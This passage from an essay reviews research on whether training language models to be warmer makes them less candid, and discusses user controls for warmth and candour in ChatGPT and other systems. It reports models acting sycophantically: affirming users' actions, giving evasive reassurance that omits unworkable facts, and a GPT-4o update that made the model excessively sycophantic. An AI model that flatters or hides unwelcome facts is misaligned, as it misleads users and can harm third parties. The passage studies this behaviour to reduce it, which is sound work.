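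Honesty changed more, falling in all three models when every reply was warm. The models trained on matched tones were more honest than the warm ones by 15, 29 and 7 points. MASK has only 125 prompts here, so the 7-point difference could easily be chance, but the other two are too large to dismiss. The prompts ask for things like a persuasive article claiming that NASA staged the moon landings. A model that declines to write such an article won't necessarily tell a user that their café will fail, so MASK tests one kind of honesty directly but provides only indirect evidence about candour.

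The factual scores fell much less than they did after the ShareGPT training. On Llama, the all-warm version lost 1 point in mathematics and none on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. That supports the paper's argument that the choice of training material matters, though the training set was also much smaller.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mostly on a model judge's empathy scores. This is close to how a developer would train the warmth specialist for a rewarded soup. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA and MASK honesty each fell by about 6 points. Most other scores barely moved. The reward included the judge's opinion of accuracy, but nothing checked the answers against known facts. This was a single training run without a comparison model, so the changes may be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than to the empathy reward.

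### Misplaced warmth, or warmth itself?

These results could mean that warmth itself reduces candour, or that the loss comes from applying warmth regardless of the task. If warmth only does harm on mathematics problems and medical facts, the software could ignore the warmth control for those requests and leave it on for personal ones. But if warmth itself does harm, the user with the café plan, who wanted kindness, would still get a less candid answer.

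The matched-tone experiment doesn't settle this, although it may seem to favour the second reading. Only about 17% of its replies were warm, so its training data differed from the all-warm version's in the amount of warmth as well as its placement. The all-warm version scored highest on the researchers' empathy measures in 17 of 18 comparisons with the starting model and the matched version. Under both readings, a less warm model would be more honest. The matched set also included about 700 replies that dealt firmly with mistaken users, so the model was trained to correct people as well as to vary its tone.

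A better test would compare warm and cold models only in conversations where warmth is appropriate. Ibrahim and colleagues come closest with their finding that the warm models' disadvantage was greatest when the user was sad, which is when most people would want a kind reply. This counts against the idea that only misplaced warmth does harm, but it isn't decisive, because the questions were still about trivia, medicine and conspiracy theories, with expressions of sadness added.

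EMO-FACT found the opposite effect on honesty. It added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after 1,664 questions. In all six versions of Llama and DeepSeek it tested, MASK honesty was 5 to 24 points higher with the sentence than without it. On medical reasoning, the emotional sentences lowered the scores of the all-warm and matched versions of Llama by 4 points each, so the warm version was no more sensitive to emotion than the matched one. But these results average four emotions, and only sadness significantly widened the gap in the *Nature* study, so the average could hide a similar effect.

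Making a model warmer doesn't always seem to make it less truthful. The plain and warm ShareGPT models did about equally well on facts despite a large gap in empathy, and the accuracy-first prompt raised both empathy and honesty. But models trained only on warm replies often answered less truthfully, and none of these training sets deliberately paired warmth with unwelcome facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, but leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. A dataset with all four combinations of warmth and candour would contain such examples.

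### Correct answers and unwelcome ones

Nearly all the tests so far measure whether a model gets a fact right, but a model with perfect general knowledge may still avoid telling someone that they treated a friend badly. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early signs that their warm models also affirmed users too readily in personal-advice scenarios, but their main results cover only questions with clear answers.

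*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) presents a benchmark that is closer to the café case. It contains 230 requests for advice, many of which include a fact that makes the user's plan unworkable. To test whether reassurance has replaced help, raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence from a reply, then judge whether the rest is still a useful answer. The warm and candid reply about the café passes because the figures and the advice about the old job remain. The warm and evasive reply fails, since the deletion leaves nothing except perhaps the remark that every café has details to sort out.

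The two researchers scored 4,134 replies from 18 models without knowing which model had written each one, and outside raters who scored a sample largely agreed with their scores. The table gives failure rates for some of the models. In the last column, the user wanted only sympathy, and a reply failed if it offered unrequested solutions instead.

| Model | Unworkable plan, no distress | Unworkable plan and distress | Sympathy only |
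|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 26.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o and the two Llama models, all of which Ibrahim and colleagues had used, failed fairly often here even without warmth training. When users were distressed, the Llama models failed more often and the two older GPT models failed far less often, so the effect of a user's emotions on candour seems to vary by model. Newer models did much better, so findings about GPT-4o may not apply to its successors.

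Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every test, which shows that one model can sympathise with a user who wants only sympathy and still tell another user that a plan won't work. The result doesn't show that the model did both in the same reply. The score depends on whether substance remains after the deletion, so a cold and candid reply would pass even when the user was distressed. Ariel and Laban also didn't make any model warmer, so their figures can't show that warmth causes the failures.

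They also tested whether these failures are simply sycophancy. Two people rated 80 replies to complicated requests that put little social pressure on the model. They judged 28 replies to be sycophantic and 6 to have lost their substance. Three replies were in both groups, and about 2 would be expected by chance. Six replies are too few to rule out a link. The sycophancy measure also counts emotional validation, so some of the 25 replies that were rated sycophantic but kept their substance may have been warm and candid.

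An experiment with social pressure is more convincing. Ariel and Laban wrote matched requests with more or less pressure, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies. Extra pressure raised the sycophancy rate by 66 points on simple requests and 49 on complicated ones, but changed the rate of lost substance by no more than 2.5 points. How much a reply flatters the user can therefore vary separately from whether it contains the answer, at least when one model does the scoring. The separation wasn't complete, because the two scores rose together among the high-pressure replies.

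The training method may matter. Ariel and Laban compared three stages of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage. On requests that combined distress with an unworkable plan, the failure rate was 52.3% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 13.8% after direct preference optimisation. Both studies of warmth training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. A developer might do better with preference pairs that rank a warm, candid reply above a warm, evasive one, but none of these studies tried that.

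### Joy, praise and agreement inside a model

If warmth and false agreement depended on the same internal signal, even careful training would not fully separate them. Two studies of model activations suggest that the signals differ, although neither examined warmth in the sense of sympathy.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) added vectors for emotions and personality traits to the activations of several models. In safety tests on Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards joy made the model less likely to correct a false statement in a question and more willing to help with forbidden requests. Steering towards agreeableness, the personality trait closest to warmth, made it agree with more stereotypes. These effects of manner on content fit the *Nature* results.

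However, anger also made the model less likely to correct false statements, so warmth can't be the whole explanation. Strong emotion of any kind may make a model's replies less accurate, or adding a large vector may degrade the model's judgment.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also conclude that prompts are effective but give little control over intensity, while vectors, whose strength is set by a number, give more control with some loss of quality. Changing the requested intensity in a simple prompt from medium to high raised the share of replies that showed the intended emotion only from 74.6% to 77.5%. Raising the strength of one vector from 3 to 5 increased the share from 50.3% to 74.5%, but fluency fell from 4.8 to 4.3 out of 5. As with ORBIT's boost, a developer would need to stop a warmth slider well short of the maximum.

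Before the steering experiments described in the previous section, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions that represent false agreement, true agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers, true and false agreement had a similarity of about 0.99, so the model represented only that it agreed with the user. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the model had separate signals for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one, even though the replies can look the same.

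The similarity between the praise direction and the directions for both kinds of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence by themselves, as with Erdogan's two parameter changes, but a further test is more persuasive. The team erased the directions for one behaviour from the activations and checked whether they could still detect the others. Erasing false agreement left praise as easy to detect as before, and erasing praise left both kinds of agreement intact. Steering one behaviour also remained selective after the team removed the directions for the other two. The geometry looked similar in four other models, from Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B.

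This result is clean partly because of how the training examples were built. Vennemeyer and colleagues added praise to replies whether or not the user's claim was correct, which kept agreement out of the praise direction. Ordinary conversations are not balanced this way, so a direction learned from them might mix the two. The study also left out emotional validation, because praise and agreement were easier to define cleanly. Sympathy ("Handing in your notice must have been frightening") differs from praise ("You are brilliant"), and the study did not test whether sympathy has its own signal, separate from false agreement.

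## Which settings users should control

A developer that can separate warmth from candour still has to decide which of the two controls to give users. Most people would accept a warmth control, as long as turning it up doesn't make the answers less accurate. A candour control is harder to justify because it would let users ask an assistant to leave out things they need to know.

### The case for an open choice

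People want different things from an assistant. The Decoder quotes Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, as saying that no single set of behaviour standards will please everyone. The same person's wishes also change. A job applicant may want to hear every flaw in a covering letter before sending it, but none of them just afterwards.

Every assistant also has some level of candour already, and its developer can change that level without asking users. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to give shorter, less flattering replies to people on the free and Go plans, while the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. A free user and a Plus subscriber who asked about the same business plan that day might therefore have received different amounts of praise. Earlier that month, Arizona's attorney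 general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed features that make ChatGPT extremely obliging in order to keep people using it. A visible control would at least show users that the level of candour can be changed.

One objection is that a low candour setting amounts to a request for sycophancy. The two differ, but often only slightly in practice. The warm and evasive café reply never praises the plan, but a user who asked whether the plan was sound would reasonably take "Every café has a few details to sort out" as a yes.

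The other objection is that the people who choose a low setting may be the ones it harms, and experiments give this some support.

### What sycophantic replies do to the people who like them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The figure is relative, so if people affirmed the user's actions in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60.

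The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Participants still rated these replies higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. *Science* published a version of the study in March 2026. For that version, Tom's Guide gives figures of 49% and 2,400 participants and reports the same preference for flattering replies.

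This is direct evidence that people can prefer replies that make them behave worse, so a developer couldn't use satisfaction ratings to find out whether a low candour setting was harmless. The evidence about a candour control is less direct, because the participants hadn't asked for flattery. Someone who had knowingly turned candour down might discount the praise, though they might also forget about the setting after a week.

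The harm in these experiments also extended beyond the user. When someone decides not to apologise, the friend or relative who would have received the apology is harmed too, and had no say in how the assistant replied.

### Comfort tonight, criticism tomorrow

Suppose the user with the café plan writes on the evening after resigning, "Please just be kind tonight. Tomorrow I want to hear everything that's wrong with it." The request is reasonable, and waiting until morning does no harm if the lease is due next week. A candour control suits this request well because the user could set candour to 0 for the evening and 4 for the morning.

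If the user is due to sign the lease at nine the next morning, raising the problem later could do as much damage as never mentioning it. The assistant could ask about the date. It could also say, "I do have some worries about the numbers, and we can go through them tomorrow." That sentence gives none of the facts on the café checklist, but it doesn't leave the user believing the plan is fine.

The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, takes a similar approach. In a passage that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to consider both what a user wants now and how the user might respond if they had more time to think or saw consequences they had overlooked. But a model shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.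 In the café example, this would allow the model to mention the worries briefly but not to give a full critique that evening.

A greater risk is that the user never turns candour back up. ChatGPT's tone settings carry over into new chats, and a candour setting that did the same would stay at 0 until the user remembered to raise it. After an evening of only encouragement, the user might also feel surer of the plan and see less need for criticism, though this is an inference, since the experiments measured people's certainty about personal conflicts, not business plans. A low setting that expired overnight would solve much of this problem.

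### A plan that endangers somebody else

Suppose a landlord who keeps candour at 0 asks for help advertising a basement bedroom. The landlord mentions that the room contains an old gas boiler and that taping over the air vent has stopped the draught. Without the vent, carbon monoxide could build up and kill a lodger.

The arguments for a candour control don't justify staying silent here. The landlord's tastes are irrelevant to the danger, and an open setting doesn't help a lodger who never sees it. The assistant should mention the vent at every candour setting, though its warmth can still vary.

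Few plans affect only the user, so a rule that gave users full control in those cases would rarely apply. The café might have employees, and its owner might have children who depend on the lost salary.

### What developers let users adjust

Dong and colleagues, who developed SteerLM, anticipated part of this problem. Their method lets a user request toxic or violent text by changing a number, which is useful for writing a villain in a game but open to abuse. They suggest that a developer could give users control over "only a subset of attributes" unless the users show an acceptable reason for wanting more. They also left the labels for hate speech and personal information out of the training, because they always wanted those attributes switched off. In general, though, they prefer giving developers explicit control over a model's values to imposing values that can't be adjusted. They were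 worried about malicious users, but many people who turned candour down would mean no harm.

On its page for Llama2-70B-SteerLM-Chat, NVIDIA advertises user control of creativity, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The model also learned from HelpSteer's other scores, including correctness, but few users would want to turn correctness down. Anyone who downloads the model can still set the other scores, because they write the whole prompt themselves. A developer can enforce a limit only when it runs the model and writes the scores into the prompt for the user.

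ChatGPT has five settings for how it talks, and Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, described them as still available on 20 October. One sets the style, which can be Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. The other four adjust warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, users can set each of these four to more, less or the default. Engadget reports that the four were added in December 2025, about a month after the Candid style.

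None of the four settings adjusts candour, so the closest option is the Candid style. OpenAI describes it as direct and encouraging, with clear warnings about risks and gaps and less small talk. It therefore combines candour with bluntness and some warmth, and a user can only switch it on or off. The warmth setting works alongside the chosen style, so a user can select Candid and then increase the warmth. The menu therefore comes fairly close to offering separate controls. OpenAI's help pages include no measurements of whether Candid replies contain more unwelcome facts than Friendly ones.

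Some of the sample replies for different ChatGPT styles differ in substance, although OpenAI says that a style changes how ChatGPT communicates and doesn't affect its abilities or safety rules. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT begins "Technically… maybe" in the Default style and "Short answer: not really" in the Candid style.

The examples for the warmth setting differ too. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the instruction for less warmth requires the same length and completeness, but the instruction for more warmth doesn't. Both sample replies to a request for interview tips are 26 words long. The warmer one spends ten words on encouragement ("You've got this. A little prep goes a long way") and omits the cooler one's advice to research the company and confirm the logistics. These help-page examples illustrate how warmth can displace content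 when length stays fixed, though they aren't a test of the product.

The help pages don't explain how OpenAI produces these effects. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent's personality* compares the ChatGPT styles to personality instructions in a system prompt. This makes written instructions a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT uses them, and it gives no reason to assume OpenAI uses any of the three training methods.

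### A typed request and a slider

OpenAI's rules seem to treat a typed request for flattery differently from a setting that produces it. The Model Spec ranks its instructions by who may override them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" as user-level rules in the February 2025 edition. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) lets users override rules at that level by asking explicitly. If the two rules have kept their rank, a user who typed "Tell me it's wonderful, whatever you really think" could probably get that praise.

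In the same edition, OpenAI also promises that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above the lowest level, which it calls "guideline". *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A slider that worked by inserting an instruction to hide bad news would be hard to reconcile with either promise, even if the user chose the setting. It is sensible to treat sliders more strictly than typed requests, because a slider setting persists and affects later questions that the user wasn't thinking about, whereas a typed request usually concerns one reply.

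The October 2026 edition makes a related distinction between manner and content. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style and now expects a model to adapt its manner to each user. A user may explicitly request a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't infer that request from what it thinks the user would like to hear. Mowshowitz objects that the deletions included kindness and love of humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. He has a point, because supportiveness includes attention to users' interests as well as a warm manner. Users can reasonably turn down the warmth, but asking for a colder tone doesn't mean they want the assistant to stop caring about their interests, such as whether the lease would ruin them financially.

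Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. More control helps people who dislike flattery but does much less for those who enjoy it, and the experiments suggest that many people do. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The company has also admitted that current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

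Settings can also lose their effect when a product changes. TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* takes its title from a user's complaint about an early trial that merged ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes.

### A fixed minimum of candour

A compromise would be to set a minimum of candour for everyone, then let users freely choose the manner and how much further criticism they want. This seems the best answer to both test cases, but the minimum can't simply be a score.

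With a minimum of 2 out of 4, a user who shared a birthday poem for their grandmother would get unnecessary criticism, and the landlord could get a reply that scored 2 for mentioning the poor light and low ceiling but left out the vent. A better rule would mark a fact on a prompt's checklist as required if someone could be badly hurt without it or if the user is about to do something irreversible. The vent would be required at every setting. The café's 96 places would be required before the user signs the lease, but could wait until morning if the signing could also wait. The poem would have no required facts, so the candour control alone would determine how much criticism to include.

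Someone has to write the rule for what counts as required, and their judgment then overrides the user's. The assistant will nag if the rule is too broad and fail to warn the lodger if it is too narrow. The three methods would also need different changes to enforce the rule.

With SteerLM, the simplest step is to stop the candour slider at 2, so that the software never writes a lower score into the prompt. But a reply may not match the requested score, and even one that scores 2 may leave out required facts. The developer would need a separate label for whether a reply includes every required fact, and would always request "yes". Users could still type "don't mention any problems", so the training data should include such requests, paired with kind replies that state the required facts anyway.

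In directional preference alignment, setting a minimum weight on candour doesn't guarantee a minimum level of candour in the replies. In the earlier example, keeping the user's angle above 27° would exclude A, the warmest and least candid reply, but the angle needed would differ from prompt to prompt. Discarding unacceptable replies during training, before ranking the rest, would be better. If A were discarded for lacking a required fact, a user who put nearly all the weight on warmth would get B, the next warmest.

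Discarding replies this way could also recover some of the balanced ones that linear weighting misses. Reply D, which replaced B in the second version of the example, lost to A or C at every angle. With A discarded, D beats C at every angle below about 38°, so a user who leans towards warmth gets a fairly warm reply that includes the bad news.

With rewarded soups, the developer could require a minimum share of the candour specialist in every mixture. That share would have to be large enough for the hardest prompts, probably those from people in distress, so everyone else would lose some warmth for no benefit. Changing the rewards is more promising. Neither specialist would be rewarded for a reply that omitted a required fact, however kind the reply was. If the two specialists then included the required facts in 98% and 99% of their replies, linear mode connectivity implies that an even mixture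 would include them in at least 98.5%. But linear mode connectivity is only a hypothesis, and it concerns averages.

Even at 98.5%, about one reply in 67 would leave out something the user or somebody else needed to know. With any of the three methods, a provider could have a second model check each reply for the required facts before the user sees it, though this would add some delay and computation. The second model would still have to identify dangers such as a taped-over vent beside a gas boiler.
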